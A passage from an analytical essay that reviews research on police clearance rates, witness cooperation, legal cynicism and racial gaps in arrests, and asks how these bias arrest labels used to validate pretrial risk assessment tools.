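| Comparison neighbourhood | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
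| Fewer victims call | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Fewer victims name the robber | 60 | 20 | 20 | 33% | 20% |
| Fewer victims agree to testify | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 30% |

A robber has the same 20% chance of arrest in the second and third neighbourhoods, but only the third has a low clearance rate. An analyst who compared clearance rates would miss the unreported robberies in the second.

In the fourth neighbourhood, victims refuse after the arrest, so the labels don't change. But if police there consulted prosecutors before making arrests, the prosecutors might turn down the ten cases without a willing witness. Police could then record ten exceptional clearances, which would keep the clearance rate at 50% while q fell to 20%. Cook notes that prosecutors are reluctant to take up a shooting case if the victim won't testify, even when detectives have solved it without the victim's help.

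### Why people refuse

NIBRS has no general measure of cooperation, so researchers rely on interviews, surveys and call logs. For *Oh hell no, we don't talk to police*, Brunson and Wade (2019) interviewed 50 young Black men from high-crime parts of Brooklyn and the Bronx who knew a lot about illegal gun markets and the resulting violence. They attribute the refusal to help with shooting investigations to rules against "snitching", fear of retaliation, distrust of the law and a belief that people should settle such disputes themselves.

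These reasons probably affect the three acts differently. Someone who fears retaliation may still call anonymously, but would have to testify by name. A victim who plans to retaliate has a reason to keep the shooter's name from detectives, because an arrest would put the shooter out of reach. Someone who thinks the police will do nothing may not bother to call.

People in this position have reason to fear retaliation. An article in Vital City describes interviews with New Yorkers from the same two boroughs who were at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Forty-eight percent had friends or relatives who had been shot, and they reported an average of 9.3 such victims.

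In *Gunshot-Victim Cooperation with Police Investigations*, White, Cook and Pollack (2021) used a survey of prison inmates to study such cooperation in Chicago. Gunshot victims often know the shooter, so police can lose their best lead when a victim refuses to give the name. But prisoners and young men close to the gun trade are unusual groups, and their answers don't show how often other victims, such as a shopkeeper robbed by a stranger, refuse to help.

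Some people refuse to help the police because of how officers have treated them. *A Conceptual Model of Help-Seeking by Black Americans After Violent Injury* draws on interviews with injured victims, and those who described repeated unfair treatment were much less willing to call 911 or to talk to officers at the scene or in hospital. Nine victims (10%) said officers had treated them badly in the current case because they had a criminal record or were under supervision, and a few had meant to help until then.

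Victims on probation or parole reported particularly unfriendly encounters, which tended to make them firmly opposed to sharing information. Their attackers may therefore be less likely to get an arrest label.

People can be reluctant to call the police without rejecting them altogether. Researchers at the University of Maryland held interviews and focus groups with 93 Black residents of Baltimore. Many were dissatisfied with how the police controlled crime, worried about racial profiling and excessive force, and reluctant to call. But the researchers concluded that participants were not "anti-police" altogether, and some wanted officers to be better trained to treat people respectfully.

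### Legal cynicism and the chance of arrest

Individual reasons for refusing to help the police could add up to differences between neighbourhoods. Sociologists study these differences through legal cynicism, a shared view in a neighbourhood that the law and the police are illegitimate, unresponsive or unable to protect people. Sampson and Bartusch introduced the idea in *Legal Cynicism and (Subcultural?) Tolerance of Deviance* (1998), which used a survey of 8,782 residents in 343 Chicago neighbourhoods. They used it to explain why people in racially isolated Black neighbourhoods could distrust the legal system and still condemn teenage misbehaviour, so residents who share this cynicism do not necessarily approve of crime.

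*Legal Cynicism, Collective Efficacy, and the Ecology of Arrest* (Kirk and Matsuda, 2011) uses data from the same research project to examine whether cynicism affects the chance of arrest. Ethnographers had observed that many crimes in poor minority neighbourhoods went unpunished, which would help explain why neighbourhoods with more minority residents had lower arrest rates. Kirk and Matsuda proposed that people who see the law as illegitimate are less likely to obey it, which leads to more crime, and that their neighbours are less likely to report crimes, so fewer are punished.

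Researchers found that crimes were much less likely to lead to an arrest in neighbourhoods where residents were highly cynical about the police than in those where residents viewed the police more favourably. If the link is causal, someone who commits a crime in a cynical neighbourhood is more likely to get a false 0.

Kirk and Matsuda also looked at collective efficacy, meaning residents' trust in one another and willingness to act together for the neighbourhood's good. It was lower in cynical neighbourhoods and mediated the link between cynicism and arrest. On this account, people who expect little from the law are less willing to act together against crime, so police make fewer arrests.

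Researchers typically test whether collective efficacy mediates the link between cynicism and arrest by checking whether the link weakens once their model includes collective efficacy. But the link would also weaken if low collective efficacy caused the cynicism, with neighbours who can't rely on each other losing faith in the law, so researchers can't use this test to distinguish the two explanations.

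Kirk and Matsuda used arrest as their outcome, so their main result doesn't show which of the three acts residents withheld. Their theory emphasises unreported crime, but the same result could appear if everyone called the police but nobody named a suspect.

The way researchers measure cynicism is also a problem. In related work from the same year, Kirk and the sociologist Andrew Papachristos combined residents' agreement with three statements: that the police were not doing a good job of preventing crime in the neighbourhood, that they could not maintain order on its streets, and that "laws are made to be broken". The first two are about police performance, so if police rarely solve crimes in a neighbourhood, its residents have good reason to agree with them. A measure like this will therefore be linked to low arrest rates even if cynicism has no effect on cooperation.

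The answers add to this concern. A third of residents agreed with the statement about preventing crime and just over 40% agreed with the one about order, but only 15% agreed that laws are made to be broken.

### Distrustful neighbourhoods still call 911

If cynical residents don't report crimes, fewer emergency calls should come from their neighbourhoods than crime levels there would suggest. In *Dual-process theory of racial isolation, legal cynicism, and reported crime*, Hagan, McCarthy and colleagues (2018) compared the three-statement measure of cynicism from the Chicago survey of 1994–95 with 911 calls from 2006 to 2008.

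More cynical areas made more calls to the police. For property crime, each one-unit rise on the cynicism scale was associated with about 18% more calls after adjusting for the area's racial composition, poverty and other conditions. The increase was about 11% with every control in the model, including the number of crimes the police recorded. The link was generally stronger for violent crime. Hagan and colleagues argue that people call because they have no alternative, even if they expect little. They cite a survey in which 93% of African Americans said they would call the police about a burglary at home, but only 35% expected an appropriate response.

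They also say they did not observe underreporting in Black neighbourhoods. Their data don't support this, because they counted calls rather than the share of crimes that led to a call. Suppose one area has 100 burglaries and 50% of the victims call, while another has 50 burglaries and 80% call. The first area makes more calls (50 against 40), although its victims are less likely to call.

The controls only partly solve this problem. Police records of crime depend heavily on calls, so they miss many of the same unreported crimes. The model also adjusts for how many surveyed residents said they had been victims, but the survey reached an average of only 4.6 people per area.

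The study also provides weak evidence that crimes drop out of the data after residents call the police. In the average area, residents made about 41 property-crime calls per quarter, while police recorded about 31 crimes. In comparable models, each one-unit increase in cynicism was associated with about 18% more calls but only about 12% more recorded crimes. Police may therefore have recorded a smaller share of calls as crimes in more cynical areas, but the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

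*Reconceptualizing the Relationship between Legal Cynicism and Contacting the Police* (Zanger-Tishler, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring willingness to call the police by using data on individual Baltimore residents instead of totals for whole areas. It also separated cynicism about the law from cynicism about the police, which most earlier research had combined. Residents who were more cynical about the law were less likely to call, after accounting for their attitudes to the police and their experiences with crime.

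The Baltimore result is better evidence about individual decisions because it compares people with similar experiences of crime. It and the Chicago result can both be true. Two of the three Chicago statements are about police performance, and people who think the police are doing badly may still call them, while people who think the law doesn't bind anyone may not. Areas with more cynical residents may also produce more calls because they have more crime to report.

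Surveys of victims also suggest that distrust of the police doesn't stop most people from calling them. Black victims tend to report crimes at higher rates than Hispanic victims, who report at higher rates than White victims, according to research reviewed in *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd* (Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald, 2022).

Bystanders may behave differently from victims. A study described in the same review compared calls about gunfire with shots picked up by acoustic sensors, which also detect shots that nobody reports. The places with the most gunfire had fewer calls per shot. People there may have become used to the sound, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they distrust the police.

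### Does distrust lower clearance, or low clearance breed distrust?

To test whether distrust stops people from calling the police, a sudden event that damages trust is more useful than neighbourhood comparisons, which can't show the direction of cause. If distrust has this effect, calls should fall soon after the event. Brantingham and colleagues looked for such a fall in New York and Los Angeles after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. They compared calls just before and just after the murder, when the effects of the pandemic should have been similar.

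Calls about violent crime rose slightly in New York, by about 0.5 per week in the average majority-Black census tract and 0.2 in the average majority-White one. In Los Angeles, calls about violent crime didn't change significantly, but calls about minor disorder fell in majority-White areas. The changes in both cities were short-lived.

The study therefore gives no sign that a collapse in trust made Black residents stop reporting violence. Like the Chicago study, though, it counts calls rather than the share of crimes reported. Mass protests began within days of the murder, and if crime rose at the same time, calls could have risen even if people became less willing to make them.

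Studies of earlier scandals don't clearly show a fall in calls to the police either. One study found that calls in Milwaukee dropped after news broke that officers had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. A reanalysis found that this result depended heavily on one outlier and on the form of the statistical model. Without the outlier, the change in calls was not statistically significant. In Baltimore, calls about matters other than crime did not change after Freddie Gray died in police custody in 2015.

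All of these tests concern calling the police. Distrust could still stop people from naming suspects or testifying, which takes more effort and carries more risk. Magee, Fortenberry and colleagues (2020), in *Neighborhood variation in unsolved homicides*, studied clearance in 1,320 Indianapolis homicides from 2007 to 2017. They measured distrust by the rate of formal complaints against the police. Homicides in the quarter of neighbourhoods with the most complaints had about the same odds of being cleared as those elsewhere.

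That result is weak evidence against an effect of distrust. Its margin of error runs from odds about 19% lower to 44% higher, and people who have given up on the police may not bother to complain to a city office. A second finding is more informative. In neighbourhoods where residents made many calls about disorder, such as drug use, disturbances and vandalism, the odds that a homicide was cleared were about 31% lower than elsewhere. Frequent calls to the police therefore don't guarantee that murders get solved.

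There is also good reason to think that low clearance rates cause distrust. Cook says people in the neighbourhoods with the most gun violence understandably see unsolved shootings as a sign that the authorities don't care, which makes victims and witnesses harder to persuade to help. Low clearance rates and distrust could then reinforce each other. The interviews with injured victims support part of this account, since some people stopped helping after officers treated them badly. But none of these studies measured trust before and after a change in clearance rates.

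The speed of recent changes in clearance rates suggests that distrust doesn't set a fixed limit on what police can solve. Philadelphia's homicide clearance rate nearly doubled in nine years. Legal cynicism can last a long time. The answers Chicago residents gave in 1994–95 still predicted 911 calls more than a decade later. An attitude that changes so slowly may explain lasting differences between neighbourhoods, but it can't easily explain such a fast rise in clearances.

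Limited police effort, rather than distrust, may explain some of the missing cooperation, since Cook and colleagues found that sustained detective work in Boston brought in key witnesses. Distrust probably has a modest effect on whether victims call the police and a larger one on whether they name anyone. The evidence for the larger effect comes mostly from interviews, because researchers have much less data on what people tell detectives than on calls.

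### Victim support in Indianapolis

If cooperation affects clearance, police should be able to solve more cases by making it easier or safer for victims to help. About 500 people survive gunshot injuries in Indianapolis in an average year. According to Indiana University School of Medicine's *IU researcher announced as William T. Grant Scholar*, the city started a support programme for survivors in 2022. Its founders were the researcher Lauren Magee, the deputy police chief Kendale Adams and DeAndra Dycus, an advocate whose teenage son was shot and critically wounded in 2014.

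The programme helps survivors with housing and emotional support, and puts them back in touch with the detective on their case. Hahn (2026), in *Why (and how) to boost violent crime clearance rates*, describes its main features as persistent outreach, protection from retaliation and continued follow-up. The programme therefore addresses several reasons people give for refusing to cooperate, including fear and the belief that the police won't help.

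*Closing the Clearance Gap* (Parker, Magee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the programme. Cook describes the study as a systematic analysis of the police department's data and says it suggests that the outreach improved gunshot victims' cooperation with the police. The Indiana University School of Medicine reports that reconnecting survivors with detectives has led to more solved cases.

The programme mainly concerns whether victims and witnesses give information to detectives. It isn't designed to increase calls, because the police already know about these shootings, and more solved cases don't show that more victims testified.

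The results are promising, but three of the study's five authors founded the programme. Victims who accept support may also differ from those who decline it. Someone who already wants the shooter caught may be more willing to answer an advocate's call and to talk to a detective, so a simple comparison of the two groups could credit the programme with cooperation that would have happened anyway.

A randomised trial should deal with this second problem. At the end of 2025, Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, awarded Magee's team $354,200 to test a text message that encourages survivors to take part. The researchers will choose at random who gets the message, without denying anyone support, and can then compare clearance and repeat victimisation between the two groups.

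Suppose 50% of survivors who get the message take part, compared with 30% of those who don't get it, and police clear 22% of cases in the group that gets the message and 20% in the other group. The message then brings in an extra 20 people per 100 and leads to two extra clearances per 100. Dividing two by 20 shows that taking part raises the chance of clearance by ten percentage points, on average, for people who take part because of the message. This assumes that the message affects clearance only by getting people into the programme.

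The trial may need several years to detect an effect of that size. With 500 survivors split evenly between the groups, chance would often produce a gap of three or four percentage points in clearance, which is larger than the two-point gap in the example. One year of cases would give a clear answer only if the message persuaded many more people to take part or the support made a very large difference to those who did.

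## Clearance differences between neighbourhoods

Police may solve a smaller share of crimes in one neighbourhood than in another because its mix of cases is harder to solve, because residents give them less help, or because officers do less work there. Researchers can account for much of the difference in case mix by comparing crimes of the same type. Many then examine whether the remaining difference is related to the residents' race, and two theories make opposite predictions about this relationship.

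### Racial threat and benign neglect

Hubert Blalock proposed racial threat theory in 1967. It holds that a dominant group feels threatened when a minority population grows, and uses the law to protect its economic and political position. If the theory is right, police will make more arrests in neighbourhoods where the minority share of the population is rising.

The benign neglect hypothesis, which Allen Liska and Mitchell Chamlin set out in 1984, predicts fewer arrests per crime in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. In a segregated city, most crimes in these neighbourhoods have minority victims as well as minority offenders, so they don't threaten the dominant group and police feel less pressure to solve them. Officers may also see the victims as less deserving, or have fewer resources there.

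*Race, Disadvantage, and the Probability of Arrest*, a master's thesis by Placzkowski (2024), reviews 15 earlier studies relevant to the benign neglect and racial threat theories. Six supported benign neglect, three supported racial threat, three partially supported it, and three found no link between racial composition and arrests.

Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Of the six studies that gave racial threat full or partial support, three looked at drug or misdemeanour arrests, while none of the six that supported benign neglect focused on those. Since drug arrests depend mostly on patrols, both theories could be right about different crimes. Several studies also counted arrests per resident, which can be high simply because crime is common. The accuracy of arrest labels depends more on arrests per crime.

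### Serious crime in Baltimore

Placzkowski tested both theories on 112,314 reports of serious crime in Baltimore from 2016 to 2018, including homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and theft. The reports came from 643 census block groups, small areas averaging about 960 residents. About 8.7% of the reports ended in an arrest.

The mix of reported crimes varied widely between block groups, with larceny making up 6% of reports in one and 84% in another. Police made an arrest in 40% of residential robberies, 28% of aggravated assaults, 14% of street robberies and 1.5% of thefts from cars. The share of all reports that ended in an arrest ranged from 0% to 25% across block groups. This was partly because of the different mix of crimes and partly due to chance, since at least one block group had only 13 reports.

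To compare similar crimes, Placzkowski used a multilevel model, which treats each report as belonging to a block group. In simplified form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = effects of the report's features + effects of the block group's features + u

p is the probability that a report ends in an arrest, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. The report's features include the type of crime, the month and whether a gun was present. The block group's features include its racial composition, poverty and housing, and the model also adjusts for the police district. The last term, u, adjusts separately for anything else in each block group that makes arrests more or less likely there.

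Arrests were less likely where more residents were Black. An arrest was about 20% less likely in an entirely Black block group than in one with no Black residents (odds ratio 0.77), or roughly 8 arrests per 100 reports instead of 10. Placzkowski considers this comparison unrealistically extreme for most neighbourhoods, although 73 of Baltimore's block groups were entirely Black and 16 were less than 2% Black.

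A ten-point difference in the Black share of residents is associated with about a 2% lower chance of arrest. Placzkowski estimates that this could amount to about 650 arrests across the city over the three years, but that figure seems mistaken, because 2% of the 9,823 arrests is about 200.

The results fit benign neglect better than racial threat, but not perfectly. Growth in the Black share of residents since 2000 had no clear effect on arrests, contrary to racial threat theory. Disadvantage had no clear effect either, although benign neglect also predicts fewer arrests in poor areas.

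Among the 76,521 reports that gave the victim's race and sex, those with White victims were about 7% less likely to end in an arrest, after adjusting for neighbourhood and type of crime. This is even harder to reconcile with benign neglect, because if officers cared less about Black victims, crimes against White victims should have led to more arrests. However, the difference was borderline statistically significant, and almost a third of all reports lacked the victim's race.

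The study period may also have affected the results, because it began less than a year after Freddie Gray's death in police custody and the protests that followed. Placzkowski notes evidence that Baltimore's police became less active after these events. If their activity fell most in Black neighbourhoods, the gap may have been smaller at other times.

### What remains after adjusting for case mix

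Adding the features of each report to the model reduced the variance between block groups by about 30%. Models of this kind tend to underestimate such reductions, so case mix probably explains more of the variance than that.

In the full model, the block group accounts for only 1.6% of the remaining variance in whether a report ends in an arrest, but that is compatible with sizeable differences between places. A report with an 8.7% chance of arrest in an average block group would have about an 11% chance in a block group one standard deviation above the average, and about a 7% chance in one equally far below. This four-point difference is separate from the effect of racial composition and about twice as large. Much of the difference between Baltimore's neighbourhoods therefore has causes that the model doesn't measure.

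Placzkowski also compared the 92,649 reports that began with a call from the public with the 19,665 that officers initiated. Just under 9% of the reports in each group ended in an arrest. After adjustment for the type of crime and other features, officer-initiated reports were about 17% more likely to end in an arrest.

The effect of a neighbourhood's racial composition on clearance did not differ clearly between reports that began with a call to the police and reports that officers initiated. Residents' unwillingness to call can't explain the gap among the called-in reports, because somebody had already called. But the comparison is imprecise, and the gap could be noticeably larger or smaller for officer-initiated reports. About two-thirds of the officer-initiated reports were for larcenies, thefts from cars or car thefts, so the result doesn't show how police treat drug possession and other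 offences that they discover through searches.

### Homicides in Indianapolis

Police learn of nearly all homicides, so unreported crime has little effect on comparisons of homicide clearance. Magee and colleagues studied 1,320 homicides in Indianapolis. Police cleared 67% of those with White victims and 51% of those with minority victims.

Their model separated the victim's race from the racial composition of the census tract, a larger area than a block group. The odds ratio for clearance was 0.57 for killings of minority victims compared with White victims (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79). It was 0.51 for killings in the quarter of tracts with the largest minority share compared with other tracts (0.39 to 0.67). If police cleared 70% of killings in the other tracts, an odds ratio of 0.51 would mean they cleared about 54% in that quarter.

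In the tracts with the largest minority share, the victim's race made no clear difference to whether a killing was cleared. This could mean that where a killing happens matters more than who the victim is, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a racial gap in these tracts as large as the citywide one.

The researchers had no data on the weapon, the motive or the investigation, and they warn against interpreting their results as causal. Differences in weapons alone are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap in clearance rates between White and minority victims. In Washington, the clearance rate was 30 percentage points lower for gun homicides than for others. Even with a difference that large, the share of victims killed with guns would have to differ by about 50 points between the two groups to produce the gap. The motive and the victim's relationship to the killer could explain more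 of it.

Homicides were also more likely to be solved in tracts with high overall arrest rates (odds ratio 1.65). Police might solve more killings where they are more active, or detectives might already know more of the likely suspects there.

### Victim's race in national data

*Homicides involving Black victims are less likely to be cleared* (Campedelli, 2024) made a stricter comparison using two national datasets for 1991 to 2020, the larger with 522,278 homicides. Campedelli matched killings that were identical on eight features, including the victim's age and sex, the decade and the police agency, then adjusted for the weapon and circumstances. Police were 3.4% to 4.8% less likely to clear a killing if the victim was Black.

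The unadjusted gap can be much larger. A Washington Post investigation that Campedelli cites, of 50,000 killings from 2007 to 2017, found that police made an arrest in 63% of those with White victims and 46% of those with Black victims. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the raw gap comes from differences in the type of killing and the police force investigating it.

Matching may also understate the gap, because one of the eight features is the number of offenders, which police may learn only by solving the case. Two killings that the same police agency investigates can also happen in very different neighbourhoods. Campedelli checked for this by adding census data on local social and economic conditions to the Post's data, and the racial gap remained about the same.

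*Police, Race, and the Production of Capital Homicides* (Fagan and Geller, 2018) examines how much of the gap comes from the county where the victim died. Fagan and Geller started with 584,189 homicides from 1976 to 2009, but their models cover only a sample of those that could carry the death penalty, such as killings during robberies. They counted a case as cleared if the FBI's record had any information about the offender, which is not quite the same as an arrest. The table shows how the odds ratio for Black victims compared with White victims changed as they added information.

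| What the model accounts for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Victim's race | 0.77 |
| Also the victim's age and sex, and the type of killing | 0.76 |
| Also unmeasured differences between counties | 0.87 |
| Also county population, racial composition and other homicides | 0.91 |
| Also police numbers, incarceration and robbery rates | 0.93 |

Adjusting for the recorded features of the killing barely changed the clearance gap, but adjusting for the county removed about half of it. Black victims were therefore more likely to die in counties where police solved fewer of these killings overall. A county can contain a whole city and its suburbs, so this result gives little information about differences between neighbourhoods.

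The study has conflicting results on counties' racial composition. In one analysis, police cleared about 75% of these homicides in counties where less than a fifth of residents were Black, and under 60% in counties where about three-quarters were. In the final regression models, though, the odds of clearance rise with the Black share of residents. These models also adjust for robbery and incarceration rates, which may explain the reversal, but the study isn't good evidence for a relationship in either direction.

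### Neighbours who act together

Mancik, Parker and Williams (2018), in *Neighborhood Context and Homicide Clearance*, combined Chicago police data with a survey of residents to estimate the effect of collective efficacy, the mutual trust and willingness to act together that Kirk and Matsuda had linked to arrests. Police cleared more homicides in neighbourhoods with more collective efficacy, after adjusting for the type of homicide and other neighbourhood features.

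This supports the idea that residents' help matters, but they also found that police cleared fewer homicides in neighbourhoods where residents moved less often. Regoeczi and Jarvis, who studied Cleveland, had given a plausible reason to expect the opposite, since people who have just moved in are less likely to know who committed a murder and may be less willing to take risks for the neighbourhood.

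Findings on poverty also conflict. *Solving Homicides*, a study of 582 killings in Rochester, New York, notes that disadvantage went with lower clearance in Chicago but higher clearance in Los Angeles. In Baltimore, disadvantage made no clear difference to arrests for serious crime in general.

Racial composition has had a more consistent effect in several of these cities. Nick Petersen, cited by Fagan and Geller, found lower homicide clearance in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods of Los Angeles, and Magee and colleagues found the same in Indianapolis tracts with large minority populations. These cities may not be typical, though, since Campedelli's review of earlier work describes mixed results on both the victim's race and neighbourhood disadvantage.

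In more recent figures from Chicago, the share of murders from 2019 to 2021 that led to an arrest ranged from 16% to 36% across the five parts of the city that Bocanegra and colleagues studied. The area with the lowest murder rate had the lowest arrest rate, while police made arrests in 34% of murders in the most violent area, so a heavy local caseload can't fully explain these differences. However, the rates aren't adjusted for case mix, and some may be based on only a few dozen killings.

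The researchers also surveyed 550 residents of these areas. About 53% said they would be likely to call the police if they witnessed a homicide, but only 40% said they would be likely to give information about a suspect. Nearly three-quarters thought that police arrested the killer at most 30% of the time. This estimate was pessimistic but close, since the actual rate was below 30% in three of the five areas.

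Residents were more willing to help in areas where police solved more murders. Each additional percentage point in an area's arrest rate was associated with a 5% rise in the ratio of residents willing to share information to those unwilling. Over the 20-point gap between the lowest and highest areas, that would make the ratio about 2.7 times as high. But with only five areas, many other differences between them could explain the pattern. Even if the link is causal, arrests could make residents more willing to help, or residents' help could lead to more arrests.

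### Police effort or residents' help?

An invented example shows why police effort is hard to separate from witness cooperation. Suppose detectives solve a killing if and only if at least one witness names the killer. They interview n witnesses, each of whom independently has the same chance, c, of giving the name. The chance of solving the case is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

| Neighbourhood | Witnesses interviewed (n) | Chance that each names the killer (c) | Killings solved |
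|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Less police effort | 5 | 10% | 41% |
| Less cooperation | 10 | 5% | 40% |

The last two neighbourhoods have almost the same clearance rate for opposite reasons. The Baltimore data and the national homicide records would contain only the final column, so adjusting for the weapon, the victim's age or the type of crime can't show which reason applies. A researcher who found lower clearance in a mostly Black neighbourhood could attribute it to police neglect or to residents' distrust, and the data would fit either explanation.

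There is some evidence for each explanation. On the police side, Fagan and Geller cite Jill Leovy's book *Ghettoside*, which describes understaffed homicide investigations in poorer parts of Los Angeles and experienced detectives who often preferred to work in more prestigious divisions. In Baltimore, residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods told federal investigators that officers were slow to answer their calls, while residents of wealthier, largely White areas described the police as responsive.

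Regoeczi and Jarvis found that having a witness improved the odds of clearing a homicide less in disadvantaged parts of Cleveland than elsewhere in the city. This finding comes closer to isolating the effect of residents' cooperation, because it compares cases in which somebody saw the killing. However, detectives may have made less effort to find and persuade witnesses in those areas.

Changes in police practice can provide better evidence about police effort. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Improving Police Clearance Rates of Shootings*, Boston's reforms to homicide investigation improved clearance relative to trends elsewhere in Massachusetts and the country. Residents' willingness to help probably didn't change suddenly when the reforms began, so the improvement suggests that police effort matters. But it doesn't show whether Boston's detectives had previously worked less hard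 in some neighbourhoods than in others.

In a more direct test, detectives would do the same extra work on randomly chosen, similar cases in different neighbourhoods. If clearance then rose most where it had been lowest, unequal effort would be a likely cause of the original gap. If a large gap remained, witness cooperation or some unrecorded difference between the cases would be a more likely cause. Researchers would also need to record how many witnesses detectives approached and how many helped.

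### Where the offender lives

Even perfect estimates of neighbourhood clearance rates would be hard to apply to arrest labels. These studies record where a crime happened or where the victim died, but a pretrial risk tool scores a person, who may commit crimes in several places.

Suppose police make arrests for 10% of crimes in one neighbourhood and 8% in another, roughly the two ends of the Baltimore comparison. If residents of each commit 60% of their crimes in their own neighbourhood and 40% in the other, their chances of arrest per crime are 9.2% and 8.8%. The difference between the two groups of residents is 0.4 percentage points, a fifth of the 2-point difference between the neighbourhoods.

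The Baltimore data don't include suspects' race or sex, so they can't show whether Black and White offenders faced different risks of arrest in the same neighbourhood. Placzkowski suggests that a Black suspect might be more likely than a White one to be arrested in a mostly White area. Kirk and Matsuda's Chicago study is more directly relevant to arrest labels because it used arrest records for a sample of individuals, grouped by neighbourhood. It also found a lower chance of arrest after a crime in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

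## Are arrests for violent crime a sound measure of violence?

Studies of neighbourhoods can't settle whether Black and White people who commit the same crime run the same risk of arrest. Some researchers who test risk tools think the risk is roughly equal for violent crime, so they prefer a label that counts only new arrests for violence, not arrests for drugs or disorder.

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, defend the use of arrests for violent crime. They examined whether a given score on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use, means the same thing for Black and White people. Their main test used arrests for violent crime, which they called "the most unbiased criterion available".

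The full argument, drawn from several researchers, rests on three claims. Victims describe roughly the same racial mix of violent offenders as the police arrest. Police are no more likely to make an arrest when a violent offender is Black. Officers have little choice about whether to act on serious violence, whereas they choose whom to search for drugs.

One practical drawback of a violent-arrest label is that violent arrests are much rarer than arrests in general. Police arrested 27% of the people in Skeem and Lowenkamp's sample for some new offence, but only 7% for a violent one. The label also didn't remove the racial gap. About 9% of Black people and 6% of White people had a new violent arrest, compared with 31% and 24% for any new arrest. If violent arrests are a sound measure of violence, the gap in them mostly reflects a difference in violence, not in policing.

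### What victims report about offenders

The NCVS, which can't cover murder, asks victims of violence what race they thought the offender was. *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (Beck and Blumstein, 2017) compared these answers with arrest records for 2010. Victims described 33.0% of violent offenders as Black, and 31.9% of adult arrestees were Black. The two shares were also within about three percentage points of each other for rape, robbery, aggravated assault and simple assault taken separately.

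Beck (2021) made a similar comparison for the Bureau of Justice Statistics in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, and separated out the crimes that police knew about. In the table, "White" and "Black" exclude Hispanic people.

| Nonfatal violent crime, 2018 | All offenders victims described | Offenders in crimes reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
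| White | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

For reported crimes, each group's share of arrests divided by its share of offenders is about 0.95 for both Black and White people. But an arrest label also misses crimes that nobody reports, so the first column, which includes those crimes, is the better comparison for a risk tool. The ratios there are 1.14 for Black people and 0.88 for White people, which would mean about 30% more arrests per Black offender than per White offender. The difference arises because police heard about a larger share of the crimes that Black offenders committed.

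That 30% is uncertain. The difference between a group's share of offenders and its share of arrests was statistically significant for White people but not for Black people. For serious violence, which excludes simple assault, the same calculation gives about 14%, and Beck found no significant difference for either group.

The survey isn't precise enough to rule out a moderate mismatch, though. Black people made up 42.8% of offenders in serious crimes reported to police and 36.1% of those arrested for such crimes, but this gap of nearly seven points was not statistically significant.

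A group's share of offenders can also look similar to its share of arrests even when its members' chances of arrest are quite different from other people's. Beck and Blumstein cite earlier work by the criminologist Michael Tonry as evidence that the two shares are close for robbery. In 1990, victims described 51.5% of robbers as Black, while 61.2% of people arrested for robbery were Black. Taken literally, these figures mean that a Black robber was about one and a half times as likely to be arrested as a robber who wasn't Black. However, Tonry left out robberies with several offenders. In Beck's 2018 data, Black people made up 43% of offenders in group attacks and 22% of lone offenders, so this omission probably made the gap look larger than it was.

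The survey and arrest figures match less closely for Hispanic people, who made up 12.0% of offenders in reported serious violence but 21.4% of arrestees. Beck warns that victims may know an attacker's race without knowing that he is Hispanic. In 9% of attacks by a lone offender, victims could not tell. If about half of these offenders were Hispanic, that would explain roughly half of the gap, but nearly all of them would have to be Hispanic to explain all of it. The survey therefore gives little support for using violent arrests to compare Hispanic people with others.

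Surveys that ask people about their own crimes offer another check on arrest records. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite research in which these surveys show racial differences in serious violence similar to those in arrests. The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for criminal justice reform, accepts in *One in Five* that for certain violent crimes, higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending rates.

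TenEyck, El Sayed and colleagues got a different result for arrests in general. In Add Health, a long-running national survey, they found that Black respondents were 92% more likely to be arrested than White respondents after adjusting for criminal behaviour. Someone who supports using arrests for violent crime to measure violence could accept this result, since arrests for drugs and other minor offences may account for much of the difference.

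### How much choice officers have

An officer on patrol can more easily ignore someone who might be carrying drugs than a stabbing. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that bias in arrest decisions therefore matters less for violent crime. Beck and Blumstein likewise expect patrol patterns and racial profiling to distort drug and weapons arrests most.

The argument is more convincing for murder than for assault. Beck and Blumstein themselves list aggravated assault among the offences that leave more discretion in arresting, labelling and charging. A pretrial tool's violence label depends heavily on assaults. For violence between partners, some states require an arrest and others leave the decision to officers, so the same assault can produce different labels in different states.

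Officers may have little choice about arresting a suspect they have identified, but detectives still decide how hard to look for one they haven't. Requiring police to act on serious violence therefore doesn't ensure that they put the same effort into every case. In Boston, police cleared fatal shootings at a higher rate than nonfatal ones, in large part because detectives kept working on them for longer.

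### Violent crime in 16 states

The remaining claim, that police are no more likely to arrest Black offenders, rests largely on NIBRS. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003), in *Race and the Probability of Arrest*, found that robberies and assaults were more likely to end in an arrest when the offender was White, even after adjusting for many features of the incident. For rape, they found no clear difference after adjustment.

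*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on a much larger scale, using about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that sent all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. The states include Michigan, Tennessee and Virginia, but not California, Texas, Florida or New York. More than three-quarters of the incidents were simple assaults.

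The analysis includes only incidents with one victim and one offender, both of whom the police had recorded as Black or White. Most Hispanic people in the data count as White. The analysis also excludes exceptional clearances. The last column below shows how many percentage points higher the arrest rate was for White offenders than for Black offenders in an average state.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
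|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
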